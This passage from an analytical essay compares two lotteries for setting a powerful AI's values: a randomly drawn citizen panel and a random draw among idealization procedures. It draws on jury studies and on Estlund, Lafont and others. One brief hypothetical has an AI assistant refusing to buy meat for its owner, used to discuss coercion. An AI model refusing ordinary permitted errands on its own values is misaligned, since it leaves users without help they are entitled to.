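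The luck that remains in a large panel also tends to do limited harm. If 52% of people favour A and the panel picks B, 52% are disappointed instead of 48%, so the public as a whole loses little unless one side cares much more than the other. An equal draw among procedures is as likely to pick one that 95% of people oppose as any other.

### Who turns up

Organisers of citizens' assemblies cannot make people attend, so they usually draw from those who agree to take part. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how a computer program then sets a probability for each possible panel that satisfies quotas. It treats the choice of participants as the best-developed part of the mathematics. Quotas balance only the characteristics that organisers count. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports that groups of people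 differ in how much weight they give to particular characteristics when they judge who represents them. It calls for selection methods that take these judgements into account while still meeting requirements for diversity, inclusion and fairness.

Some of the people chosen for an assembly also drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares dropout across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education left at disproportionately high rates.

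A skewed pool is a separate problem from bad luck in the draw, and a larger panel makes it worse. Suppose 52% of the public favours A but only 48% of those willing to serve do. A panel of 11 would still choose A about 45% of the time. A panel of 1,001 would choose it about 10% of the time, so it would go against the public's majority about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### When discussion changes minds

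So far the analysis has treated the panel as a small opinion poll with a binding result, but organisers convene people because they may think differently after hearing evidence. Brustle and colleagues take up the political scientist James Fishkin's view that an assembly's decision should approximate what the whole population would decide if it deliberated. On that view, p in the formula should be the support A would have after deliberation. Nobody knows that figure in advance, and for idealization procedures it could be far from A's current support, since few people have heard of these procedures.

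Deliberation adds luck only if it moves panels differently, perhaps because one has a persuasive member. If it moved every panel in the same direction, two panels would agree even if both abandoned A for B. Suppose such accidents shift a panel's support for A up or down with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, whatever the panel's size. With average support of 60%, A's chance with a panel of 101 then falls from 98% to about 82%. Even with a million members, A would lose about 16% of the time, because the shift against it would exceed 10 points that often. The 10 points are only an illustration, but enlarging a panel cannot remove luck that affects all its members at once.

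Researchers need to run several panels on the same question to measure these shifts, but they seldom do. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) says it is "still quite unexplored" whether panels' decisions reflect the population's preferences.

*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) reports the best test, two citizens' juries of 17 people each in Greater Manchester. Both lasted three days, followed the same programme and heard the same five witnesses. The researchers chose the jurors from 355 eligible applicants to match national demographics and views on privacy. Before and after the jury, each juror said which of seven kinds of organisation should have access to linked health records.

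| Who would get access | Jury 1: yes votes out of 17, before → after | Jury 2: yes votes out of 17, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Health service staff deciding which services to fund | 10 → 15 | 7 → 17 |
| Health service staff studying prescribing | 15 → 15 | 14 → 17 |
| University staff studying prescribing | 9 → 15 | 14 → 14 |
| Local authority staff planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
| A private company comparing deaths after surgery for a hospital | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |
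| An insurer setting premiums | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| A drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 7 → 12 | 5 → 10 |

Before deliberating, the juries' majorities were opposite on only one question, the first, and deliberation brought them together on it. Afterward they matched on five questions and were opposite on two, those about local authorities and the private company. Both juries had started at no on these two, and only the first jury moved to yes.

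On each of the two disputed questions, 16 of the 34 jurors ended up saying yes. If the whole population were that evenly divided, two random panels of 17 would have opposite majorities nearly half the time, even without discussion. The disagreements are therefore roughly what the binomial formula predicts for close questions, and they don't prove that discussion made the outcomes more random. The results on the local authority question do suggest that discussion played some part, because the second jury began with more support than the first and ended with less.

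*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two identical five-day juries of 18 people, held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Jurors chose among three AI systems, ranging from a fully explainable one that was less accurate than a human expert to an unexplainable one that was more accurate. The two juries voted similarly on stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants and criminal justice, but not on job recruitment. There, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors gave six votes to each. If the Manchester jury had been choosing an idealization procedure, it would have needed a tie-break, perhaps by lot.

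Three Scottish juries on windfarms differed much more. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, measured jurors' views of wind power on a scale from −12 to +12. All three juries started on the positive side. Those in Coldstream and Aberfeldy ended at 0.9 and 2.3, but the 14 people in Helensburgh ended at −8.2. Helensburgh was the only place with a windfarm under consideration, which may explain part of the gap, and two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream. There was also bad luck with attendance. The recruiters had assembled a balanced group for Helensburgh, but most of those who failed to show up were moderate supporters of wind energy. The one remaining supporter reported feeling like "the only one". Age, gender and education did not explain jurors' opinions, so demographic quotas would not have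 corrected the imbalance.

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, separated the effect of discussion from the luck of who is drawn. They brought the same online jury back together on similar cases and changed everyone's pseudonyms, so that members didn't know they had deliberated together before. Earlier research had suggested that chance remarks early in a discussion would lead a group to different verdicts, but the juries were as consistent as individuals. This suggests that discussion alone shifts verdicts only modestly, although the result doesn't cover juries made up of different people.

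These studies fit the simple formula fairly well. Panels mostly agree when opinion is lopsided and often disagree when it is closely divided. But none of the paired juries had more than 18 members, so we can only guess how often two panels of 100 would agree, especially on a subject as unfamiliar as idealization.

### Who writes the options and who briefs the panel

The people who write the shortlist can change the odds of an equal draw. If the draw is between coherent extrapolated volition and one other procedure, each has a 1/2 chance. But coherent extrapolated volition could start from all living people, from adults only, or from people and some animals. If organisers list these as three separate procedures, the chance that some version of it wins rises to 3/4. With ten versions it would be 10/11. This can happen without bad faith, since its supporters may have worked out their idea in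 more detail.

Organisers could give A and B half the tickets each and divide A's half among its versions. They would then have to decide which procedures count as versions of the same one, for example whether a long deliberation with an AI adviser is a version of B or a separate procedure. Arithmetic can't settle this, and the answer changes the odds.

Splitting can hurt A just as badly on a panel. Suppose each member has one vote and the procedure with the most votes wins. If A's 60% support divides equally among three versions, each has 20% and B has 40%. A panel of 101 would then choose B about 99% of the time, although most people prefer any version of A to B. A run-off between the top two avoids this, because A's supporters unite behind the remaining version and A again wins about 98% of the time. Organisers of a panel can therefore fix the problem by choosing a good voting rule, but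 with an urn they have to judge which options are alike.

A panel also protects better against weak options. If somebody adds a third procedure that 1% of the public supports, an equal draw gives it a one-in-three chance, while a panel of 101 would almost never choose it.

On the other hand, a panel depends heavily on the people who brief it and can be misled, unlike a random draw. In the Scottish juries, opinions changed most on the first day, when jurors heard the witnesses, and hardly at all in the weeks of reflection that followed. Thompson and colleagues concluded that witnesses could strongly influence what jurors thought during the process. In the AI juries, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation in the two medical scenarios but not in the other two. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have contributed to this. The medical witnesses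 included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for a stroke charity, while the witnesses in the other scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts.

The wording of the question matters too. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, a study of four very small mock juries, all but three jurors said they believed the defendant was guilty, but two of the juries acquitted because members thought the evidence fell short of the legal standard. A panel asked which procedure it likes best might likewise answer differently from one asked which procedure would be safe to impose on everyone.

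Organisers can limit this influence. Tully and colleagues appointed an independent body to review the materials, rehearsed the process with members of the public, and asked jurors each day whether anyone had tried to sway them. Most saw no bias, though one interpreted differences in presentation quality as a deliberate attempt at manipulation. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes citizens' panels on the use of personal data, cites research finding that such panels are "not easily manipulated by elite framing". That finding is less reassuring for idealization procedures than for subjects like abortion, where members arrive with experience and opinions of their own. Most members would know only what the witnesses had told them about the procedures, and many of the available experts would have written or worked on one of the options.

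### One draw that nobody can repeat

People can accept a good deal of luck in decisions they make often. If the Riksdag had settled 100 tied votes by lot, each bloc would have had about a 96% chance of winning between 40 and 60 of them. In a single draw for an AI's procedure, A's supporters have a 50% chance of getting everything they wanted. Otherwise they get none of it, and no later draw can make up for the loss.

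In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the experiment with drawn raters described earlier, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) prove that training on everyone's weighted ratings has the same target as the average over every panel the lottery could have drawn. Averaging removes the luck of a single draw, but it is hard to see how to average procedures such as coherent extrapolated volition and a century of public debate.

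A panel of 101 makes a single decision much more predictable, but it does so by removing most of the minority's chance of winning. If 40% of people favour B, an equal draw gives them an even chance of getting it, while the panel gives them about a 2% chance. Whether they are owed more than that is a question of fairness to the losers, which these probabilities don't settle.

The more serious risk is that one of the procedures has a flaw that would ruin the future. If A and B are on the shortlist and one of them is disastrous, an equal draw picks it half the time. A panel does better only if its members can recognise the flaw. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet used the binomial formula to calculate how often a majority is right, with p as the chance that each voter judges a question correctly. If people judge independently, a larger group gets closer to certainty of being right when p is above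 one half, and of being wrong when p is below it. A panel of 1,001 people who had all heard the same misleading experts could choose the disastrous procedure almost every time, while an equal draw would still choose it only half the time. This slightly favours drawing the procedure if people have reason to suspect that everyone shares the same mistake.

With panels, organisers can check a decision before it takes effect by convening a second panel. Two panels of 101 would agree about 96% of the time if public support for A were 60%, but only about 55% of the time if it were 52%. Disagreement would suggest that the question is close or that the deliberations went differently. Tully and colleagues ran their juries in pairs partly to check their results. Drawing a second ticket from the urn would provide no new information, because the odds are already known.

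The harm from an unlucky draw also depends on which procedure wins. Under a long deliberation, the AI avoids irreversible steps while people argue, so if that was the wrong procedure to draw, there may be time to change course. If the draw wrongly picks a procedure that the AI carries out quickly, the mistake could be permanent. Giving both procedures the same number of tickets treats these mistakes as equally bad. Organisers who care most about avoiding a permanent mistake would have a reason to give the reversible procedure more tickets, or to leave out any procedure that couldn't be stopped.

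## Does a fair draw give either method legitimate authority?

Suppose organisers run either lottery fairly, with no tampering and, if they are drawing people, an equal chance of a seat on the panel for every adult on Earth. The result still binds people who wanted a different idealization procedure, so it needs some moral authority, whether or not those people feel that it has any. Fairness is the obvious source of that authority, because a lottery offers little else, but several political philosophers think it isn't enough.

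### The coin-toss argument

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, an essay from 1997, attacked the view that democratic decisions are legitimate simply because a fair procedure, majority rule, produced them. His argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that fairness is all that makes a democratic decision legitimate.
2. When people prefer different options, tossing a coin between the options is perfectly fair. In Estlund's words, "Nothing could be fairer."
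3. A parliament that tossed a coin between two tax bills would therefore make law as legitimately as one that voted.
4. But a coin toss would give citizens no strong moral reason to obey the law, and would give the state no strong warrant to enforce it.
5. Fairness therefore contributes little to the legitimacy of democratic decisions, and most of it must come from something else.

Much depends on Estlund's claim that nobody would owe a coin toss much obedience, which he assumes without defending. Sweden's Riksdag settled tied votes by lot, and the laws decided this way stood, but this is not a clear counterexample because Estlund has in mind a body that tosses a coin instead of voting.

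Perhaps legitimacy depends on people arguing before they decide. To test this, Estlund imagines a "post-deliberative coin flip". Citizens argue for as long as they like, then somebody draws one of the options that anyone still supports, each with an equal chance. If only fairness counts, this is as good as a vote. Anyone who thinks the vote is better must believe it is more likely to select a better option.

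Estlund concludes that a legitimate procedure must be fair and must do better than random choice at reaching good decisions. Reasonable citizens of every outlook must be able to accept that it does so, and that no rival meeting these conditions would do better. His theory, epistemic proceduralism, doesn't require every decision to be right. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, quotes Estlund's comparison with a jury. If a mistaken verdict had no authority, jailers and police officers would have to act on their own opinions of the defendant's guilt. Likewise, if engineers had to respect a panel's choice only when it was correct, each would have to work out the best idealization procedure alone, and the panel would serve no purpose.

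Drawing the procedure is very close to the post-deliberative coin flip. An equal draw is a random choice among the listed procedures, so it does no better than chance among them. But if careful people wrote the shortlist, drawing from it does far better than picking at random from every procedure anyone could describe. Estlund makes a similar point in passing about yes-or-no votes, where somebody has already cut a much larger set of options down to two and we would want to know how. On his theory, then, any authority the drawn procedure has comes from how the organisers made the shortlist. A panel could add to that authority if its members choose better than chance.

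Estlund objects much less to another kind of lottery, which he calls Queen for a Day, in which officials pick one voter at random to make each decision. This is a panel of one, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of public support, as it would in a draw among the options weighted by support. He knows of no strong moral argument that this is worse than ordinary voting. It is fair, and if most voters judge better than chance, it does better than a coin toss. Voters who aren't picked lose very little power, because a single vote almost never decides an election.

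His remaining doubt is about the quality of the decisions. A majority would outvote a few evil or exceptionally wise people, but a draw could make any one of them queen. Estlund thinks the chances of an evil queen and a wise one roughly balance. That is plausible for a long series of decisions about taxes and roads, but if an AI's value target is chosen only once, no wise queen can be drawn later to repair what an evil one did.

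### Is an equal draw fair to people?

One defence of fairness denies that a coin toss between options is fair. The coin gives each option an equal chance, but voters, not options, have a claim to equal treatment. Some democratic theorists therefore defend lottery voting, in which everybody casts a ballot and one ballot drawn at random decides. Each voter has the same chance of deciding, and more popular options are more likely to win, though the majority's choice can still lose. These are the same odds as in Queen for a Day. A defender of fairness can then agree with Estlund that a coin toss between tax bills would lack authority, but attribute this to its unfairness to voters.

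For idealization, this defence recommends giving each procedure tickets in proportion to its support rather than one ticket each, so somebody would first have to poll the world's adults on a subject most of them have never heard of. Estlund argues that fairness doesn't require an option's chance to grow with its support, and that an equal draw can look even fairer because nobody's view suffers for being unpopular. That seems to confuse fairness to views with fairness to the people who hold them. In the earlier example of four thousand people against four billion, an equal draw gives each member of the small group about a million times as much influence on the result.

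Other philosophers have tried to justify authority without claiming that it produces good decisions. Estlund contrasts his theory with that of the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the Christiano who proposed modelling a human brain), who emphasizes political equality that everyone can see. Estlund grants that an approach based only on equal roles has a real advantage, because nobody has to claim that the decisions are of high quality. This matters for idealization, where such claims are very hard to support. Drawing one ballot in public makes equality about as visible as it can be. A panel gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but its more persuasive members have more influence once they start talking.

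A different reply to Estlund accepts that voting is better than a coin toss, but for the less controversial reason that voting is more likely to select what most people think best. This reason doesn't require voters to be able to detect an independent standard of justice. On this view, a large panel is much closer to an ordinary democratic vote than either kind of urn is, because it is far likelier to pick the majority's favourite.

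What most people think best also depends on more than their first choices. Suppose A, B and C are each the first choice of a third of humanity, and everyone's second choice is D, which might be a long deliberation with strong safeguards. Two thirds of people prefer D to any one of its rivals, so a panel that voted on the options in pairs would almost certainly adopt it. Lottery voting would never select D, because nobody would name it on their ballot. An equal draw among the four options would select it a quarter of the time.

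Most people currently have no opinion about idealization procedures. A panel can report what 101 people came to think after several weekends of evidence, but someone would still have to explain why their view counts as what most people think.

### What would it mean to choose well?

Estlund assumes that some political options are better than others by standards that are in some way objective. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he acknowledges that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers. The assumption is easier to accept for a tax rate than for an idealization procedure, where the dispute is partly about what the standard should be.

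Steingrüber and Baum raise a difficulty with using Condorcet's theorem to show that large groups choose correctly. The theorem assumes that there is a fact for the voters to get right, but people turn to democratic methods for setting an AI's values partly because they are unsure whether such facts exist.

Estlund's standard is less demanding than the word "objective" suggests, because it only has to be logically independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision. It can therefore be hypothetical. For example, a decision could count as good if equals would agree to it in an ideal discussion. This gives "deciding well" a meaning for most political questions, but it doesn't help here, because a description of an ideal discussion is already most of an idealization procedure. Anyone who judges the panel's choice by what people would choose under ideal conditions has taken a side in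 the dispute the panel is supposed to settle.

Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, is more pessimistic about deliberation in general. Theorists like Estlund start from the fact that reasonable people hold deeply different values. Hall argues that such people will recognise a reason as good only if it fits their existing commitments. An assembly of them will end up with several competing sets of reasons, each reasonable to hold, and no way to decide between them, so it will do no better than a random choice. If this is true of a panel choosing an idealization procedure, Estlund's theory gives no grounds for preferring the panel to drawing the procedure by lot.

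Hall probably underestimates how much people learn from one another. The second Manchester jury on health records, for example, began divided over whether staff who decide which services to fund should have access, and ended unanimously in favour. This doesn't prove the jurors were right, but they evidently recognised reasons they had not started with. Hall's argument is stronger for idealization than for health records, since the jurors could all imagine a badly planned health service and most would agree on what was bad about it.

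A group can also choose well even if no procedure is the best. For Estlund, good performance depends partly on how far a decision is likely to fall short of the best one, so avoiding terrible choices counts. Nearly everyone would see some features of an idealization procedure as defects, such as hiding contrary evidence from people or being impossible to halt once started. A group that can spot such defects does better than chance by almost any standard. The people who write the shortlist could screen for these defects first, and if they were thorough, a panel would have little left to add. The panel's advantage over drawing a procedure by lot is that it could catch defects the writers missed or had a reason to overlook.

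Estlund wants to claim that citizens decide better than chance, but without saying which of them are wise, since any list of qualifications would be open to reasonable dispute. Instead, he describes circumstances in which discussion might work well. Every adult may take part, people sincerely address justice instead of their own group's advantage, and they judge arguments without regard to who makes them. They also bring varied experience of life and are healthy and secure enough to have time for politics. A well-run panel could meet most of these conditions, although only its members would take part. But his list also includes a conception of justice that everyone shares and knows they share. It is hard to see how a panel drawn from the whole world could meet that condition, and if it did, there might be little left to decide.

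A panel that does better than chance might still not do well enough to have legitimate authority. Monaghan imagines a barista who flips a coin to guess whether each customer wants a latte or a cappuccino. Everyone in the queue wants a latte, and the coin is weighted to come up latte 50.01% of the time. The barista will probably be right more often than not, but he has hardly any justification for his beliefs. Monaghan thinks a barely reliable political procedure likewise confers barely any legitimacy, or none if legitimacy has a threshold. Since political decisions can lead to deaths, he wants far more than "better than random". An AI's value target would require even greater reliability.

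He also requires that a procedure's failures not be predictable, and that they be spread fairly evenly across the population. A panel could fail both requirements. If every witness had helped to write one of the options, a bad decision would be predictable. And since some groups drop out of assemblies more often than others, any mistakes might fall mostly on them. An equal draw among procedures gives each one on the list the same chance, but the list can be skewed, because a procedure with no influential sponsor may never get on it.

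Monaghan distinguishes a procedure's legitimacy from another reason for going along with it, which is that nothing better is available. Organisers who could not safely wait might have to rely on that second reason. They could then defend the draw by its consequences, but they could not also claim that dissenters owed the result respect because of how it was reached.

### Do the people left out have to defer?

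Some theorists would let panels do far more than choose a single procedure. The philosopher Alex Guerrero proposes what he calls lottocracy, which would replace elected legislatures with about twenty bodies drawn by lot, each responsible for one area of law. Members would serve well-paid three-year terms. In a reply to Yoram in *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition*, Guerrero says he thinks elected politicians may misunderstand the problems most people face and, even when they understand them, may serve other ends, such as enriching an elite. He expects people drawn by lot to do better on both counts.

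The political philosopher Cristina Lafont, the most prominent critic of such proposals, argued in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that letting panels make decisions would make the political system as a whole less democratically legitimate. According to Buchstein, Lafont's main argument is that panel members hear evidence and change their minds, which is the reason for convening them, and then no longer think as the public does. The public never authorised them and cannot hold them to account. When the panel and the public disagree, everyone else has to accept the decision without having gone through the reasoning that led to it, which Lafont calls "blind deference".

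The first Manchester jury went from opposing to supporting letting local authority staff see health records. If a panel like this had the final say, a woman in Leeds might still be against it, as most of the jurors had been at the start. The organisers could tell her that the jurors had thought about it for longer than she had, but not that the jurors represented her opinion.

Lafont turns this into a dilemma. Supporters say that a panel is a mirror, because its members resemble the population, and also a filter, because discussion removes ill-informed opinions. Lafont points out that it is a mirror only before the discussion and a filter only after it. If organisers justify the panel's power by the quality of its opinions after discussion, they ask the public to defer to a better-informed few, which she regards as deference to experts. If they justify it by resemblance, they have no reason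 to put the panel's later opinion above the public's present one, which leaves only deference to the majority.

A panel could mirror very little public opinion about idealization, because few people have any yet. Its supporters would therefore have to rely on the filter, the claim that the panel speaks for what the public would think given more knowledge and time. Such a panel is itself a small idealization procedure, a complication that Lafont doesn't discuss. Organisers who gave it power would be using one disputed account of how to improve people's values to choose among others. They would be rejecting, before the panel meets, the view that a few weekends of discussion mostly teach people to agree with persuasive speakers. Drawing the procedure does not prejudge the question in this way.

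Organisers could ask the public to approve the panel's choice in a vote, but Lafont (2017) also objects to this, because voters who don't know the panel's reasons will decide on their uninformed opinions and the benefit of deliberation will be lost. In the Canadian provinces of British Columbia and Ontario, assemblies chosen by lot proposed new electoral systems by majorities of 146 to 7 and 94 to 8, but neither proposal passed the public vote. Buchstein blames the thresholds that the governments had set. That fits British Columbia, where about 58% voted yes and the threshold was 60%, but not Ontario, where only about 37% did. The assembly in Ontario did not speak for the voters, who may not have followed its reasoning or may have heard enough of it and disagreed.

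### Replies to Lafont

Buchstein accepts most of her case but thinks it leaves room for exceptions. He allows two, politicians' pay and electoral rules. Politicians have a personal stake in both, and he adds that the public has few informed preferences about them. For pay, he cites a commission in Washington State that has set the salaries of elected officials since 1987. Ten of its 17 members are voters drawn by lot, and the legislature appoints the other seven, who must have expertise in management. The commission meets in public, and its members have to explain their decisions to critics. Buchstein thinks it has largely taken politicians' pay out of populist campaigning.

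Idealization seems to meet both conditions, since hardly anyone has an informed preference about it and whoever expected to control the AI would have a stake in the choice. The panel also can't override the opinion of someone who has none. But people may form strong opinions once they learn what a procedure implies, for example that it would let an AI's predictions outweigh the teachings of their religion. The Washington commission is also much less risky than such a panel, because it sets salaries again every two years and the elected legislature that created it could presumably abolish it.

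Guerrero does not answer Lafont directly in his comments on the review, but they suggest a reply. He would want people's informed consent before any switch to the new system, and he would start with small experiments that had popular support. His system would also include Structural Assemblies, whose randomly chosen members would revise the rules for the other bodies. On this view, citizens authorise the system even though they do not choose the people in it. His criticism of elections also suggests that Lafont asks more of panels than existing governments deliver, since elected politicians already make decisions that most voters never follow in detail.

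The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who favours giving real power to bodies chosen by lot, likewise thinks that a majority can authorise a method of selection without choosing the individuals. She emphasises that such bodies are open to everyone and that membership rotates. Her argument depends heavily on rotation. An Athenian who lived to old age had a good chance of serving on the Council, so he might expect to rule and be ruled in turn. If organisers draw a single panel of 1,001 from the world's adults, each person's chance is about one in six million, and there are no later draws.

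Estlund's defence of Queen for a Day suggests that the small chance of being drawn is not an objection in itself, because a single voter's chance of deciding a world referendum would be smaller. If power means the chance to decide the outcome, the people outside the panel lose almost none. Lafont can reply that citizens in a democracy also argue in public, receive reasons and try to change one another's minds. People who lose a vote can keep doing this and win the next one. She would let panels contribute recommendations to public debate but not replace it.

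Estlund also gives a reason to doubt that deference has to be blind, because he distinguishes obeying a decision from surrendering one's judgement to it. He imagines a pack of 1,000 cards printed with moral claims, 999 of them true. Someone cuts the pack and reads that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. She may accept that the card is almost certainly right, yet the claim may still not seem true to her. Estlund thinks she doesn't have to change her mind, and neither does a citizen whose side loses a vote. The citizen has a duty to comply, within limits, much as a professor puts up with an unjust system for assigning classrooms.

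This answers Lafont fairly well for ordinary laws, because the losers comply but can still campaign for change. It is less convincing for an AI's value target. Once an AI has started to reshape the world, the losers' compliance may not matter, and their campaigns may have no chance of success. Estlund also allows that some injustices are so great that there is no duty to obey, and the stakes of an idealization procedure are high enough that a bad choice could easily be one of them.

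Lafont's dilemma doesn't apply to drawing the procedure, because nobody claims that a random draw resembles the public or improves its opinions. The losers would not have to treat anyone else's judgement as better than their own, which some might find less insulting. But her underlying complaint is that people have to live under a decision without access to reasons for it, and drawing the procedure makes that problem worse. A panel at least has some reasons to report, though whether anybody could give the kind she asks for is a separate question.

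### The dispute over democratic AI values

In a 2025 paper on AI, Schuster and Kilov similarly ask what would give people who disagree about morality a good reason to accept a system's controversial outputs. The reason could be epistemic, meaning that the system's moral judgements are likely to be sound, or political, meaning that the judgements come from a process with the standing to settle the matter. They conclude that crowdsourced moral judgements, training on human ratings, and constitutional AI provide neither kind of reason.

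Steingrüber and Baum answer that these techniques solve only the technical problem, so a constitution could come from a vote or from a committee of philosophers. They have a point, but Schuster and Kilov's demand then applies to the choice of values. Somebody still has to make that choice, and the people affected still need a reason to accept it. Both lotteries operate at this stage.

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish authority, the power to give others a duty, from coercion, the power to restrict what they can do. They think coercion is the more pressing worry with AI. To show that a democratic method is needed to prevent illegitimate coercion, its supporters must establish four claims:

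1. An AI's values can coerce the people who use it.
2. Without a special justification, such coercion would be wrong.
3. A democratic method can supply the justification.
4. A method that relies on experts cannot prevent the wrong.

They doubt that any of these is easy to establish. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. Its owner can buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, so nobody coerces her, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody while other shops are open. If developers offer many AIs with different values, the problem largely goes away. But if one AI is powerful enough to reshape the world, people can't switch to another. It is therefore much easier to argue that an AI's values can coerce people for the systems that idealization proposals are meant for than for today's chatbots. Steingrüber and Baum add that the coercers would be the people who set the values,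 not the AI. That would include the members of a panel. If the procedure is drawn from an urn, the coercers would presumably be whoever wrote the shortlist and agreed to build the result.

Those who claim that such coercion is wrong appeal both to deep uncertainty about values and to confidence that coercion needs a justification, and the two are in tension. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that they may be compatible if we are surer of some moral claims than of others. Supporters of idealization could give the same reply, and those who write the shortlist could base it on the surer claims.

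It is harder to show that a democratic method can supply the justification. Its rules already contain moral assumptions, such as that every vote should count equally, and some people might reasonably reject them. Everyone affected might also agree only on a minimum too vague to direct an AI, so that somebody would have to add the rest. A global panel might agree that the AI should avoid cruelty and irreversible mistakes without settling which idealization procedure to use. An equal draw among procedures always produces a complete result, but it gives the people affected no say in it. A panel gives 1,001 people a say and everyone else a chance of being drawn. If political justification requires that each person actually have a say, neither method provides it.

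The final claim must be defended against an alternative that uses no lottery. Experts could weight moral theories by how likely each is to be true and choose the option with the highest weighted score. Steingrüber and Baum cite this rule, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. Suppose experts give 70% credence to a moral view on which coherent extrapolated volition is 1 point better than a long deliberation, and 30% to a view on which it is 10 points worse. The weighted difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3, so they choose the long deliberation even though they think it is probably slightly worse. This rule accounts for disagreement and provides a reason for the result. But the experts must compare points across moral theories that may share no common scale, and the answer depends on whose credences they use.

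Estlund would object that people can reasonably dispute any choice of experts. Hall thinks that excluding clearly ignorant people, instead of promising power to the wise, avoids this objection. Collective Constitutional AI did something like this when it screened out people who knew nothing about AI. For a panel, Hall's idea might mean testing members' understanding of the procedures before they vote. This would probably improve the decision, but it would also give whoever wrote the test some control over the result.

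Supporters of democratic methods sometimes argue that people know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument needs more evidence. It also fits badly with idealization, because the case for idealizing people's values is that their present judgements are often mistaken. A panel, or the people who write a shortlist, would have to use those same judgements to decide how to correct them.

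### How the two methods compare

| Test | Drawing deliberators | Drawing the procedure, one ticket each |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone in the pool has the same chance of a seat; persuasive members then have more influence | Procedures have equal chances; people do not have equal influence |
| Authorisation | Needs an outside source | Needs an outside source |
| Accountability | Members can explain themselves but lose their role afterwards | Nobody made the final choice; only the shortlist writers can answer for anything |
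| Tendency to decide well | Better than the shortlist alone if members can spot remaining defects; worse if they share a mistake | Exactly as good as the average procedure on the shortlist |

A panel drawn by lot does better on equality than a lottery among procedures, unless each procedure's share of the tickets matches its public support. The panel also usually decides better. Its advantage on accountability is smaller than it seems, because we hold officials to account mainly by threatening to remove them or reverse their decisions, and neither threat has much force against panelists who make one irreversible choice and then disband. With either method, most of the useful checking would have to happen before the developers act on the result.

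### Neither lottery can authorise itself

Both methods need somebody to decide whether to hold a lottery, who or what goes into it, and whether the result is binding. A fair draw can't give these decisions authority, because people make them before the draw. Supporters of lottocracy recognize this difficulty, which Yoram calls a bootstrapping problem. He acknowledges that an assembly drawn by lot cannot design itself, so some elite will inevitably set up the first one.

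Elections have the same problem. Estlund notes that Rousseau, who tried to ground majority rule in the common will of all citizens, still relied on a prior unanimous agreement to decide by majority. People in most democracies no longer worry about this, perhaps because they have had many chances to amend the rules they inherited. They might not have such chances to amend an AI's value target.

One solution is a world referendum on whether to hold the lottery. This faces a difficulty that Flanagan's *Elected Monarchs?* describes for theories that define democracy by political equality alone. If equality means an equal say over the laws themselves, then familiar kinds of representative government aren't democratic. But an elected dictatorship counts as democratic if people need only an equal say over the procedure for making laws. Voters in a world referendum could approve a panel or an urn,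 but they could also hand the choice to the head of one AI company. Anyone who thinks that last result would be illegitimate must believe that the approved method needs merits beyond having won a vote. A referendum also needs a voting rule and an electorate, and nobody currently has the power to set these for the whole world.

Estlund stops the regress differently. On his view, a decision has adequate support if someone can defend it on grounds that it would be unreasonable to reject. The defence doesn't have to satisfy, for example, a man who refuses to obey because he insists on being king. So a lottery might be legitimate without anyone's prior vote, if the case for it would satisfy every reasonable person. The case for an equal draw would be that all the listed procedures are decent and no available reason ranks them. Reasonable people could reject this, perhaps because they thought another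 decade of philosophy would produce a ranking, or because their own favourite was missing from the list. The case for a panel would be that a cross-section of humanity, properly informed, decides better than chance. Hall's readers could reasonably reject that, and so could citizens of a country the organisers had left out. Neither case looks strong enough yet, though a long public argument over the shortlist might improve both.

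The first organisers will probably be a company or a government with no mandate from most of the people affected. Yoram thinks the important question about any such beginning is whether it constrains the body it creates or leaves that body free to redesign the system. By that standard, an organiser with doubtful authority should hesitate to shortlist any procedure that later generations could not revise, since choosing it would make a temporary lack of authority permanent.

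## Can anyone give reasons for the result?

Organisers without a mandate can still explain themselves, and people who must live with an AI's value target will want them to. Suppose a woman in Lagos learns that the AI will follow coherent extrapolated volition. She might ask why the organisers used a lottery, why the shortlist contained these procedures, or why coherent extrapolated volition won instead of the long deliberation. Years later, she might ask why the AI refuses to let her city dam a river. Someone who calls a lottery arbitrary could be complaining about any of these.

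| What she asks | If organisers drew deliberators | If organisers drew the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Why use a lottery? | It gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, brings in varied experience and makes bribery hard | Nobody can rank the options, or the reasons likely to decide the matter would be bad ones |
| Why this shortlist? | The organisers' reasons for including each procedure | The same reasons |
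| Why this procedure and not another? | The members' reasons, but not why those people had seats | The lot fell that way |
| Why does the AI act as it does? | Whatever reasons the adopted procedure produces | Whatever reasons the adopted procedure produces |

The organisers give the same reasons for the shortlist under both methods, but those reasons matter more when the organisers draw the procedure, because no panel can then reject a weak entry. The organisers should be content for any procedure on the shortlist to win. They could then tell the woman why coherent extrapolated volition was good enough, though not why it beat the long deliberation. Shkurko's *Social Randomization* discusses a similar proposal for research grants, in which funders would draw at random among the applications that meet a minimum standard. An applicant who lost could still learn why the winning project deserved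 money.

### When reasons run out

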